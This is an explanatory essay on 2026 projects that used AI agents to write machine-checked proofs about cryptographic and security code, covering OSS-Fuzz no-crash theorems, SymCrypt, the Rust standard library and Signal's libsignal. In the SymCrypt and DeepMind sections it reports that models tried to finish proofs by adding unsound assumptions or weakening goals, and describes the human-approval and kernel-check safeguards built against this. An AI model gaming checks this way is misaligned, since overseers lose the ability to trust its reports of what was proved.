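In March, *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026) had found a very different result on low-level cryptographic code. GPT-5.3-Codex completed only about 5% of the benchmark's proofs in HOL Light. The benchmark uses more verbose versions of about 70% of the statements to make recall harder. The low score may reflect the older model, the difficulty of reasoning about machine instructions or the limited setup, which the paper describes as a preliminary baseline. The result is a reason not to extend results on contest problems to cryptographic assembly without a new test.

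A benchmark can be wrong even if no model has seen it. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found bugs in the reference specifications of CLEVER, a benchmark for verified programs in Lean. Several independently trained models wrote specifications that disagreed with the references, and machine-checkable arguments confirmed the flaws. If the models had memorized the references, they would have copied the bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes more generally that Lean can confirm a proof even when the benchmark's statement doesn't match what its designers meant.

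### Outside the specification

These tests provide good evidence that current models can write long, valid proofs when people decide what must be proved and automatic checks prevent changes to it. The code tested has mostly been arithmetic, ciphers and well-known algorithms. The results therefore strongly support automating proofs about the computation of an authentication tag or the arithmetic behind a signature, but only indirectly support doing so for a login system.

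Sun and colleagues exclude several properties from CryptoProver's proofs. CryptoProver does not prove that the code's timing is independent of secrets, so it would miss the leak in a `verify` that stops at the first wrong byte. It also does not prove that the underlying cryptography is secure. ShannonProver addresses that kind of theorem for an algorithm, but not for the code.

The number of proofs is also a poor guide to what they establish. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI coding agents that wrote and verified security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification. The software includes a TLS 1.3 client and a certificate authority, so it is closer to authentication than most of the tests above. The verifier proved 49,280 goals, but many goals in such a project are typically checks such as whether an array index is in range. A TLS client could satisfy thousands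 of these and still accept a certificate for the wrong name.

CryptoProver can detect when code and its contract disagree. The agent can submit a counterexample, and the system stops once a machine check confirms it. A contract that demands too little, like the one-sided specification that an always-true `verify` satisfies, produces no counterexample, so CryptoProver would not detect the problem. It would probably finish sooner with that contract than with the right one.

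## Projects in which proof attempts exposed bugs

When nobody has yet proved a piece of code correct, a stuck proof may mean that the code is wrong. In CryptoProver's main test, other people had already proved the code correct, so a stuck proof only meant more work for the agent. Several teams attempted proofs of unproved, widely used software in 2026, with very different results.

### Fuzz tests as theorems

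Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, collaborated on the largest project and published their results on October 22. They worked on libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. These libraries come with fuzz tests, short programs that pass a string of bytes to some part of the library, such as the function that reads an XML file.

Anthropic and Theorem used the same short programs to state theorems. If P is a compiled fuzz test, including the library code it calls, the theorem is:

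for all inputs x shorter than 64 MB: P exits normally on x

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 fuzz tests from 123 libraries exit normally on every input shorter than 64 MB. A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and expects to be true whenever the program reaches it. There are more than 2^500,000,000 inputs under that limit, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

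According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications. This made the approach practical for so many libraries because nobody had to write down what, for example, an XML parser should do.

The theorems are about compiled programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, so they rely on the models of the processor and of Linux being accurate but not on the compiler being correct.

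The proofs described in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) total about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. OpenNET adds that they are written in Rocq, and that a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. A proof about machine code applies only to that exact code, so a new release of a library, or the same release built with a newer compiler, needs its own proof. The yearly cost of keeping 123 libraries verified therefore depends on the cost of having Claude adapt existing proofs, which may differ from the cost of writing the first ones.

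### From a stuck proof to a patch

Suppose a parser copies a name from a file into a 256-byte buffer. To prove the copy is safe, Claude has to show from the program's earlier checks that the name's length n is at most 256. If the program checked this bound before copying, the goal follows. If it didn't, nothing in the program supports the goal, and it stays unproved.

An open goal identifies the instruction and the condition that might fail there. Claude may have overlooked a limit on n elsewhere in the program. If there is no such limit, a file with a 300-byte name should make the program write past the end of the buffer, and running the program on that file shows whether it does. If it does, the theorem is false and cannot be proved. The developer then adds the missing check and recompiles the program, and the proof attempt starts over on the new version.

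OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, and some logic errors.

Anthropic's tests of its own models offer a rough comparison with ordinary bug hunting. The company regularly runs them on about 7,000 OSS-Fuzz entry points and asks them to cause a crash. With one run on each, Claude Mythos Preview caused about 600 crashes, or roughly one for every 12 entry points, and two earlier models caused far fewer. Proof attempts exposed hundreds of bugs from 239 fuzz tests, or about one or more per test. This comparison overstates the advantage of proof, because a proof attempt takes far more work than a single run and may also expose minor faults that an attacker couldn't use. But the difference suggests that many bugs remain in code that fuzzers have tested for years.

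Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the company verified critical parts of the Monad blockchain's software and found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed when reviewing the code at a high effort setting. One likely reason is that a reviewer chooses where to look and can stop at any time, whereas a proof is not complete until it covers every path.

This advantage depends on having something definite to prove. In Anthropic's test of bug-finding methods, informal proofs did far better when the researchers told the model which rule the code was breaking. The no-crash theorem provides a rule that suits almost any program, but it is a weak one for authentication code.

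### Not crashing and checking correctly

The faulty version of the toy function `verify` compares only as many bytes as the caller supplied. If the caller supplies a 40-byte tag, the function can read past the end of the 32-byte MAC. An attempt to prove the no-crash theorem would get stuck on this memory-safety error. The developer might respond by refusing tags longer than 32 bytes. The proof would then succeed for every input, but the function would still accept an empty tag from anyone.

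A theorem that OpenSSL never crashes could have been true despite all eight of its 2026 authentication flaws, because in each case the program ran normally and reported success.

The theorem also rules out failed assertions, so its strength depends on the assertions in the program. If a fuzz test asserted that every tag `verify` accepts equals the complete MAC, the theorem would rule out accepting an empty tag. But fuzz tests often just call the library and check for crashes.

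Anthropic and Theorem also proved some programs functionally correct, which is closer to what authentication code needs. OpenNET describes a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, with a proof in Verus that it behaves like CPython, the standard interpreter. Because the proof depends on a formal description of CPython's behavior that could be wrong, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs through both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and the remaining 850 or so differences were all known edge cases.

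### The machine in the model

The no-crash proofs do not cover problems with threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) or faulty hardware. The verified programs run on RISC-V and include a small C library called musl, but Leip quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run the 123 libraries on x86 or ARM processors and dynamically load a different C library, glibc.

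Someone who uses libexpat on a laptop is therefore not running the program that Claude verified, so the theorem doesn't apply to their copy. The bug fixes still help this person, because developers can make the fixes in the C source code that all versions share.

On October 30, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a Lean proof about an x86 program that includes glibc. The proof covers every run from the moment Linux starts the program until it ends, and Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. It took serious work even for a simple program, because glibc does a lot before the program's own code begins. The glibc string comparison routine that the team's processor uses has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while musl's RISC-V routine has 14 and 4.

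The result still assumes one particular processor model, a single thread and no dynamic linking, and it allows the program to crash during glibc's startup. Zellic calls the release a research preview.

### Checking SymCrypt against the standards

In Microsoft's work on the SymCrypt library, Ho and colleagues prove that Rust code in and around the library never panics, which is how Rust stops a program after an error. They also prove that the code returns what the published standard requires, a much stronger result than the absence of crashes.

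The engineers write ordinary Rust. A tool called Charon extracts the program from the Rust compiler in an intermediate form, and another, Aeneas, translates it into Lean functions that don't mention memory or pointers. This is possible because Rust strictly limits which parts of a program may change a piece of data. In the Lean version, every operation that could fail is a separate step. One small function in ML-KEM, for example, finds the remainder of x divided by 3,329 with two multiplications, a shift and a subtraction. Its proof must show that the second multiplication doesn't overflow, that the subtraction doesn't go below zero, and that the result is the correct remainder. Lean proves all three automatically.

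In total, 237,160 lines of Lean support theorems about 16,680 lines of Rust. The amount of proof varied a lot between algorithms:

| Algorithm | Lines of Rust | Lines of Lean stating the standard | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC and HKDF | 371 | 195 | 1,025 | 3 |
| SHA-3 and SHAKE | 1,741 | 140 | 10,823 | 6 |
| AES and AES-GCM | 3,194 | 205 | 21,815 | 7 |
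| ML-DSA | 3,352 | 500 | 35,006 | 10 |
| ML-KEM | 2,349 | 308 | 25,389 | 11 |
| FrodoKEM | 1,337 | 347 | 15,532 | 12 |

HMAC needed little proof because it mostly calls a hash function, which has its own proof. The cases that needed more proof combine difficult arithmetic with code for several kinds of processor. The HMAC and FrodoKEM code is still experimental, like the ML-DSA code.

A person checking this work has to read only the Lean versions of the standards, the trusted descriptions of processor instructions, and the main theorem for each public function. The first two come to 2,827 lines, about 1% of the total.

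Special processor instructions were a weak point in libcrux, where a model of multiplication multiplied one input by itself and ignored the other. The SymCrypt team models 133 instructions and other low-level operations, 11 as axioms and 122 as ordinary Rust functions. It can run these functions and compare their results with the real processor's, which would quickly expose an error like the one in libcrux.

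The proofs don't cover timing leaks or the C interface through which other programs call the Rust code. Many of the bugs in libcrux were in this kind of connecting code.

### A comparison that accepted different data

FrodoKEM lets two parties agree on a secret key and should resist quantum computers. The receiver decrypts the incoming message, re-encrypts the result and compares the new ciphertext with the one that arrived. If they differ, the sender did not follow the rules, and the receiver must not return anything that depends on the decrypted secret. Like the check in `verify`, this comparison must accept a correct value and reject everything else.

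In the Rust code for FrodoKEM, this comparison was wrong. The function goes through two arrays of 16-bit numbers, takes the exclusive-or of each pair, and combines the results with a bitwise "or" into a single 16-bit number, diff. So diff is 0 if the arrays are equal and something else if they are not. An ordinary "if diff is 0" could leak information through timing, so the function calculates its answer with arithmetic instead:

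mask = the lowest 8 bits of ((diff − 1) >> s)

The subtraction uses 32 bits and wraps around, so 0 − 1 gives 0xFFFFFFFF. The shift >> s drops the lowest s bits. The mask should be 0xFF for equal arrays and 0x00 for different ones. The correct value of s is 16, but the code used 8.

| diff | Are the arrays equal? | diff − 1 | Mask with s = 8 | Mask with s = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0x0000 | Yes | 0xFFFFFFFF | 0xFF | 0xFF |
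| 0x0007 | No | 0x00000006 | 0x00 | 0x00 |
| 0x0200 | No | 0x000001FF | 0x01 | 0x00 |
| 0xFFFF | No | 0x0000FFFE | 0xFF | 0x00 |

If the arrays differ, diff − 1 is at most 0xFFFE and fits in 16 bits, so a shift by 16 always leaves 0. A shift by 8 leaves the upper byte of diff − 1. For the 255 values of diff from 0xFF01 to 0xFFFF, that byte is 0xFF, and the function reports that two different arrays are equal. Most other values give a mask that is neither 0xFF nor 0x00. Only 256 of the 65,535 values of diff that different arrays can produce give the right answer. A shift by 8 would have been correct for arrays of single bytes.

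The faulty function can still pass a reasonable-looking test. For example, when it compares the arrays (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4), the only difference is between 3 and 4, whose exclusive-or is 7, and the function correctly returns 0x00. Ordinary testing could have caught the bug with the right inputs, since comparing two long arrays of random 16-bit numbers would almost certainly produce 0xFFFF and expose it.

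The theorem doesn't depend on that choice. In ordinary notation, it says:

for all a, b of equal length: ct_equal(a, b) = 0xFF if a = b, and 0x00 otherwise

If a contains only 0xFFFF and b contains only 0, the theorem requires 0x00 because they differ, but the faulty code returns 0xFF. This counterexample makes the theorem false, so nobody could have proved it. After the team changed the 8 to 16, Lean proved the theorem automatically.

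Proving a weaker theorem would not have exposed the bug. The faulty function never crashes or reads outside its arrays, so a no-crash theorem about it is true. It also returns 0xFF whenever the arrays are equal, so it would satisfy a specification that only required it to accept correct data.

The theorem covers only arrays of equal length. The function checks the lengths only in debug builds, and its loop runs over the first array, so in a release build it would report an empty first array as equal to anything, just as the faulty `verify` accepts an empty tag. The proof for any function that calls this one therefore has to show that the two lengths match, which works as long as the callers have proofs too.

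### Bugs that others also found

Ho and colleagues describe two other errors in detail, and in both cases someone else found the same error without a proof:

| Code | Error | How the proof exposed it | Who else found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAKE, a hash function with output of any length | Some output bytes were wrong if the caller collected the output in pieces of uneven size | The proof got stuck on the case where a piece starts in the middle of an 8-byte block | SymCrypt's developers, by comparing the output with that of another program |
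| ML-KEM | A runtime assertion said that a number is always below 3,329, but it can equal 3,329 | The AI agent produced a counterexample | An outside audit |
| FrodoKEM | The comparison shifted by 8 bits instead of 16 | The theorem was false | Nobody, as far as the paper mentions |

The SHAKE error shows that a stuck proof can point to a specific bug. The function wrote its output in three phases, and the middle phase always started at the beginning of the caller's buffer, so it could overwrite bytes from the first phase. The error had no effect when the caller asked for all the output at once, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA collect output in several calls. The agent couldn't finish the proof for exactly this case, and it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix.

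Proof exposed only three bugs in SymCrypt, and two of them were also found by other means, so the project is little evidence that proof finds errors that good testing and auditing cannot. The clearer advantage of proof is that one method found all three bugs and also covers cases that nobody tested.

The proofs also showed that some steps in correct code were unnecessary, including loops that never needed more than one pass, and the team removed them. Category Labs also says that verification often makes code simpler and sometimes faster.

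### What the proofs cost

Ho and colleagues estimate that verifying this code from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust on average. At three dollars a line, the 16,680 lines would cost about $50,000. This covers the AI models' work but not the salaries of the people who built the tools, reviewed the specifications and directed the agents.

The team's first proof of the fast multiplication step in ML-KEM took about six months. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalize, write and verify an entire new algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. The researchers do not calculate a productivity gain from this comparison, because both the tools and the models changed greatly during the project.

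To compare models, they gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 seven hard proofs from HKDF, ML-KEM and SHA-3. They thought each would take a person hours and hundreds of lines of Lean. Only Opus 5 completed all seven, each in a single session. It was about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and 2.5 times cheaper, and its proofs were about the same length.

Seven proofs are too few for a precise ranking, but the comparison may understate Opus 5's lead. The averages include only successful runs, so they leave out the time and cost of the hardest proofs for any model that failed on them. The result also fits CryptoProver's test, where a newer model finished in less than a fifth of the time.

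More than half of the theorems have proofs shorter than 100 lines, and only 14 proofs are longer than 500 lines. Some of the hardest, such as the proof for FrodoKEM's encryption step, needed a model with a context window of about a million tokens.

The models still tried to complete proofs by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goals. The team therefore requires a person's approval before agents can edit the specifications, axioms or program code during proof work, a safeguard similar to CryptoProver's. People also review the main theorems before the agents start the expensive work of proving them.

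### Stuck proofs that were not bugs

Sometimes a proof gets stuck on correct code because the reason the code is correct is hard to state. For example, ML-KEM has to fill an array with 256 numbers below 3,329. It reads 12-bit numbers (0 to 4,095) from SHAKE's output and discards those that are too large. About 81% are acceptable, so the loop finishes quickly in practice. But the code doesn't limit how many numbers it might discard, so a proof that the loop always ends gets stuck.

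The SymCrypt team used an argument that cryptographers Manuel Barbosa and Peter Schwabe published in 2023. SHAKE produces its output by repeatedly scrambling an internal state in a reversible way. There are finitely many states, so the sequence must eventually return to its starting state, which contains many zeros. Those zeros give the number 0, which the loop always accepts, so the array must eventually fill up. An agent wrote the 1,400-line proof in less than an hour. No user would ever have noticed the missing argument, because returning to the starting state would take an astronomically long time.

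The best evidence on how often a failed proof means a bug comes from Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses. Rust's rules prevent most memory errors, but the library has about 7,500 functions marked "unsafe", in which programmers take over some of the responsibility for preventing them from the compiler, and another 3,000 that use unsafe code internally. Developers had reported more than 74 memory-safety bugs in the library in three years, so there was reason to expect more.

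*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that started in November 2024 as an open contest with cash rewards. After 16 months, contributors had written only 725 proof tasks by hand for Kani, the main tool, and progress had leveled off. The team then built Autoharness, which generates the tasks automatically. For each suitable function, it writes a small program that calls the function on unknown values of the right types, and Kani checks every path for errors such as reading outside an array. This is close to turning a fuzz test into a theorem, but only for one function at a time.

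| Kind of function | Tasks generated | Verified | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10,977 | 10,194 | 93% |
| Safe, but uses unsafe code internally | 1,126 | 970 | 86% |
| Unsafe | 4,645 | 806 | 17% |
| All | 16,748 | 11,970 | 71% |

Cook and colleagues attribute the 4,778 failures to missing models, time limits and features that Kani doesn't support, and none to a flaw in the library. Some failures also occur because Kani tries values that no proper caller would create. For instance, the library's type for lengths of time stores a number of nanoseconds that must be less than a billion, but Kani doesn't apply this limit unless someone specifies it. The team classes such failures as "needs contract".

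About 80% of the failures were in unsafe functions, where a bug would do the most harm. A real error could be among them, but confirming that requires contracts that specify which inputs are allowed. Only 989 functions, including those with handwritten tasks, have a proof against a contract so far. Kani also doesn't check for some kinds of memory error, such as data races.

Several factors may explain the contrast with the hundreds of bugs from OSS-Fuzz. Many of the OSS-Fuzz libraries are in C, which lacks Rust's protections, and the Rust library has had unusually careful review. Claude also worked on each stuck proof at length, whereas Autoharness generates a standard task and moves on. The most useful difference for anyone planning such a project is what the theorem covers. A fuzz-test theorem covers a whole program that starts from a string of bytes, so an input that violates it makes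 that program fail, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the test. A proof about a single function may fail because of a value that the rest of the program never produces, so somebody has to work out whether the program can produce it.

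## Proving authentication in Signal's code

The no-crash proofs and the Rust campaign each established a modest property for a great deal of code, whereas Google DeepMind proved much more about a single program. On November 10, 2026, Chaudhuri and colleagues published machine-checked proofs about a compiled program built on libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol. The theorems concern secrecy and authentication when an attacker controls the network. Antipov (2026) explains in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* that variants of the protocol protect chats in Signal, WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger. The proofs don't automatically extend to all of these apps.

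### How two phones authenticate each other

Alice may write to Bob while his phone is off, so Signal opens a conversation with PQXDH, a handshake that needs no response from Bob at that moment. Bob's phone has already uploaded several public keys to Signal's server. One is a long-term identity key, and the others are shorter-lived "prekeys" signed with it. Alice's phone downloads them, checks the signatures and creates a fresh key pair.

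The phones then use Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each side combines its own private key with the other side's public key and both arrive at the same value. Let DH(X, Y) be the value that the keys X and Y produce. Leaving out an optional one-time key, the session secret is

secret = KDF(DH(ID_A, PRE_B) ‖ DH(FRESH_A, ID_B) ‖ DH(FRESH_A, PRE_B) ‖ S)

KDF is a function that hashes its inputs into a key, and S is a random value that Alice's phone encrypts to Bob with a quantum-resistant algorithm. Authentication comes from the two values that involve identity keys. An impostor who has neither Alice's private identity key nor Bob's private prekey cannot compute DH(ID_A, PRE_B), so they cannot produce a message that Bob's phone will accept as Alice's. Alice doesn't sign the messages, so Bob could not prove to a third party who wrote them.

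A large quantum computer could compute the Diffie–Hellman values from the public keys alone. S would still protect the session from someone who records traffic today and tries to decrypt it years later. But anyone can encrypt a value to Bob, so S doesn't identify Alice, and PQXDH's authentication still depends on classical cryptography.

Once the phones share a secret, the Triple Ratchet gives every message its own key. A ratchet replaces a key with a new one in a way that nobody can reverse. The phones delete old keys to get forward secrecy, which protects past messages if someone later steals the current keys. They also keep mixing in fresh random secrets as the conversation goes back and forth. This gives post-compromise security, which protects future messages after a theft. The older Double Ratchet does all this with classical cryptography. The Triple Ratchet mixes its output with that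 of SPQR, a quantum-resistant ratchet that Signal added later.

Each encrypted message also carries an HMAC tag. Signal's code has long shortened this tag to 8 bytes, so the forgery bound includes a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of guessing the tag on each attempt.

### The authentication theorem

In words, the authentication property is that if Bob's program accepts a message as Alice's, then Alice's program sent that message to Bob, unless the attacker already held the secrets that protect it. In the style of Lowe's formulas, the usual way to write such a property is

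Accept(B, A, i, m) ⇒ Send(A, B, i, m) ∨ Exposed(A, B, i)

Accept(B, A, i, m) means that B's program accepts m as message number i from A. Send(A, B, i, m) means that A's program sent it. Exposed(A, B, i) means that the attacker had obtained enough secret keys to compute the key for message i. The formula must hold in every run in the symbolic theorems, but may fail with a small probability in the computational ones.

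Most of the difficulty lies in defining "exposed". Suppose a thief copies all the session keys from Alice's phone on Monday and afterward only listens. Messages that Bob accepted before Monday remain covered, and new messages are covered again once the two phones have exchanged fresh secrets. In between, the thief could forge a message in Alice's name, and no theorem about this protocol can rule that out. A thief who uses the stolen keys to take over the conversation may also prevent the recovery, which is why Antipov reports that it holds only under certain conditions. If the definition of "exposed" were too broad, the formula would be easy to prove but nearly useless, because a theorem that counts every message as exposed rules out no forgeries.

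Like non-injective agreement, this formula does not exclude replays. If Bob's one-time keys have run out, the PQXDH handshake alone doesn't stop someone from resending Alice's first message, so injective agreement for that message depends on the code that keeps track of received messages.

DeepMind proved ten theorems. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational analyses cover message confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against classical attackers. A separate symbolic theorem covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum attacker. This split matches the protocol's design, since PQXDH isn't designed to authenticate anyone against a quantum attacker.

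### From security goals to accepted proofs

DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, consists of an agent that writes specifications under human guidance, a model of the processor, a team of agents that write proofs, and a gatekeeper that decides which proofs to accept.

The specification agent turned Signal's security goals into Lean statements, which Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft. People set the goals and approved the results, and experts reviewed every specification. To make a statement like the one above precise, someone has to decide which inputs the attacker controls and which output counts as accepting a message, because a compiled program has no built-in "accept" event.

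The processor model is a formal description of AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors. It represents the machine as registers and memory, and each instruction as a rule that changes them. For example, the instruction "EOR W0, W1, W2" puts the exclusive-or of registers W1 and W2 into register W0. A tag comparison compiles into a sequence of instructions like this one. By applying the rules in sequence, a prover can show that the result register holds "equal" only if all the bytes matched.

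Proofs about compiled code don't rely on the Rust compiler or on the kind of source translation that dropped security details in Symbolic Software's experiments with hax. They are harder to write because optimizing compilers merge functions and rearrange their steps, so the prover has to recover structure that was plain in the source. The proofs still rely on the processor model, and a wrong rule for one instruction, like the one in libcrux, could make it possible to prove a false theorem about the real program.

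The proving agents ran on Gemini Carbon and worked autonomously. The gatekeeper accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. So an agent could choose any lemmas and strategy but could not succeed by proving something easier, which is how the agents in several earlier projects had cheated.

The gatekeeper is only as reliable as Lean's kernel, which had accepted the false Collatz proof in July. DeepMind published the Lean files, so anyone with enough computing power can recheck them with a later version of Lean or an independent checker.

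### Six and a half million lines

The program contains about 560 kilobytes of machine code, or 140,000 instructions. The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of Lean, or about 46 lines per instruction. Anthropic's no-crash proofs used roughly 33 lines per instruction to prove a much weaker property. The comparison is loose because those proofs were written in Rocq and covered code for a different processor.

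DeepMind published two figures for the size of the proof. The summary attached to its announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", while the text gives over six million, which agrees with the paper. The smaller number may be an outdated count, but that is a guess.

Commenting on Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, a reader named Clive Robinson asked who was going to read six million lines, and estimated that a paperback has about 10,000. At that length, the proof would fill 650 paperbacks, but the roughly 26,000 trusted lines, which people do have to read, would fill fewer than three. An expert can read that much, though formal definitions take longer to read than a novel.

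DeepMind's agents also audited the work and flagged about 1% of "the codebase" for a person to check again. If the codebase means all the Lean code, that is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the size of the trusted base. The team calls this a massive time savings. The audit also shows that the reviewers did not consider the work finished once the kernel had approved it.

### What the team inherited

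Five specialists directed the agents, and the project took four weeks. This was far faster than the verification of seL4, but the team could build on years of other researchers' work on the same protocol.

*An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, by Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023), describes how researchers and Signal's developers modeled the handshake in two automatic provers, the symbolic ProVerif and the computational CryptoVerif. The full paper, *Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol*, identifies several flaws in the written specification. None was exploitable in the Signal app, because the programmers had made choices that the specification did not require. A proof about the design alone must assume such choices, whereas a proof about compiled code can rely on them only if they are in the program.

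Bhargavan (2025) reports in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that Cryspen worked with Signal on SPQR from the beginning of the design through to the implementation. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) is the first formal analysis of that ratchet to cover all its features, including messages that arrive out of order. Experts had therefore examined the design in several ways before DeepMind started. The four weeks were spent connecting a well-understood protocol to its code. A company's own login protocol that nobody has analyzed would need its design analyzed as well.

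The new proofs also corrected some of the old ones. Antipov reports that the team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet. None of the 15 was a fault in Signal's code. A gap is a step in a paper proof that doesn't follow as written, though the result may still be true.

Chaudhuri and colleagues claim the first proofs that connect protocol-level security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The qualifications matter because researchers had already proved injective agreement for source code implementing WireGuard, and Nasrabadi (2025) describes CryptoBap, a framework that verifies security properties directly on the machine code of protocol implementations for ARMv8 and RISC-V processors. Some news reports dropped the qualifications and described Signal as the first widely deployed protocol with a verified implementation. The narrower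 claim is easier to defend because the DeepMind proofs link the standard compiler's output for a major library to theorems about an attacker.

### Two old bugs put back

AlphaProof Code found no new vulnerability in the parts of Signal it covered. One would hope for this result in a library with Signal's history of expert review, but it makes the system harder to evaluate, because specifications too weak to rule anything out would also have produced it.

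The team therefore took two real bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long before and restored each of them in a test build:

| Restored bug | What AlphaProof Code proved |
|---|---|
| The program kept an unsafe session state | This version violates a symbolic security theorem |
| The program failed to check a public key properly when two parties connected again | This version violates a symbolic security theorem |

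For each restored bug, DeepMind's agents proved that the security property is false, and Lean checked that proof too, so no later attempt could prove the property for that version. This is a stronger result than the one in Wired's account, quoted by Schneier, which says the system showed that these versions could not be formally verified. Failing to find a proof would have been inconclusive, as most of Kani's failures on the Rust library were.

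Such a proof shows that some sequence of events breaks the property under the model's rules for attackers, but not how hard the attack would be in practice.

Both bugs involve authentication code in the broad sense, and the public-key bug is an example of an incomplete check. The program probably ran normally despite them, in which case a proof that it never crashes would not have ruled them out. The specifications did rule out both, which is evidence that at least some of them are nontrivial.

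However, the evidence is limited. The team chose the two bugs itself, and two are too few to estimate how many others the theorems would exclude. Developers had published both fixes, so the models could have seen them in training, and an agent that knows a bug exists has an easier job. Both bugs also violated symbolic theorems, so the test gives little direct information about the computational theorems, which include most of the results on message authenticity. Nobody has reported testing Signal's specifications on the scale of the search for wrong acceptances in Alive2.

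### What lies outside the ten theorems

Ganglani (2026) argues in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that the proof establishes that any bugs in the library, known or unknown, don't break a particular list of security rules, not that Signal now has zero bugs, as is popularly believed. The list doesn't cover crashes. A program that stopped on a malformed message could satisfy every theorem, because a stopped program neither leaks a message nor accepts a forged one.

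VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists several other exclusions, and most of them affect authentication:

| Outside the proof | How authentication could still fail there |
|---|---|
| Key generation | If private keys are predictable, an impostor can compute them |
| Side channels | Timing or power use may reveal a key, and the theorems would still hold |
| Group chats | Group messages use different authentication code |
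| Several devices per user | Someone may link a device of their own to a victim's account |
| The Android and iOS apps | An app may call the library wrongly or ignore its answer |

The apps deserve particular attention because libsignal leaves some decisions to the program that calls it, including whether to trust a contact's identity key. This is an API contract like the one that left the tag's length to the callers of `verify`. If an app trusted every key, it would accept an impostor's, and the theorems about libsignal would still be true. DeepMind verified libsignal inside a small command-line program, not inside the apps that people use. According to VPNLab, the team expects the results to apply to the mobile apps only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged.

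The theorems also assume that Alice has Bob's real identity key. Symbolic Software (2026) analyzed a model of Signal with its protocol checker, Verifpal, and found that all six of the security properties it checked, including authentication and secrecy, failed once an attacker could replace both parties' identity keys. The firm calls this result expected, since no ratchet can help two people who started with the wrong keys. Signal has a separate mechanism for checking keys and added an automatic version in August 2026. AlphaProof Code did not examine that feature in the finished app, although it may matter as much as the ratchet to an ordinary user.

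WhatsApp users learn even less from the result. VPNLab points out that the proof did not cover WhatsApp's software, although a 9to5Mac headline announced that the analysis had proved WhatsApp's encryption secure. Antipov mentions independent research from 2026 that found differences between libsignal and WhatsApp Web's implementation.

The symbolic theorems make the usual assumption of perfect cryptography, which can hide conditions that real algorithms must meet. For example, the security proof in the 2023 analysis of PQXDH needed the quantum-resistant algorithm to bind the shared value to the right public key, in addition to providing the secrecy normally required.

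The computational theorems assume that the underlying algorithms are sound, which nobody has proved. Proofs can show that a program's routines compute those algorithms correctly, as CryptoProver's did for Signal's curve arithmetic. The byte-order mistake in libcrux was in a routine of this kind. Outside reviewers of DeepMind's trusted base should therefore look closely at any routines it assumes are correct.

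The program also depends on things its own instructions don't determine. It gets random numbers and file contents from Linux, so a theorem about it requires assumptions about what Linux returns, and also that the processor behaves as the model describes. These assumptions are reasonable for most purposes, but an attacker who controls the phone can read and write messages without touching anything the theorems cover. A sound protocol still defeats an attacker who controls only the network, so the maxim a commenter quoted on Schneier's blog, that without security on the device itself "you've got worse than nothing", is too harsh.

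Schneier said the work "seems like a good thing". Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said it gave the company "even greater confidence" in the code's privacy guarantees. Signal already had proofs about its designs, and the new proofs extend them to a compiled program.

### One build of one version

Like the no-crash proofs, the theorems hold only for one exact build, libsignal 0.105.4 and its companion library for SPQR, compiled for 64-bit Arm Linux. They don't cover Signal's desktop app when it runs on Intel or AMD processors, which have different instructions, or the iPhone app, which runs on an Arm processor but is compiled differently.

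Signal releases new versions of libsignal often. *From Specs to Apps* (2026), a study that verifies and monitors models of Signal and WhatsApp, cites libsignal 0.88.1 and dates it to 2026. If Signal skipped no version numbers, the library advanced by 17 versions in less than eleven months. That is an average of more than one version a month, while the original proof took a month.

Adapting the proof to a new release should take less work than writing it, because much of the code stays the same and agents can reuse the approved specification unless the protocol changes. But the compiler may move or rearrange code whose source hasn't changed, so even a small edit could affect many of the 6.5 million lines. There is no public measurement of how much of this the agents can repair by themselves, which is the figure that would matter most to Signal.

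Google DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost. It told Wired that the approach is computationally demanding, and Swarat Chaudhuri, the paper's first author, said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software. Cost probably also explains why even a large company started by verifying one library, and why it put that library in a small test program.

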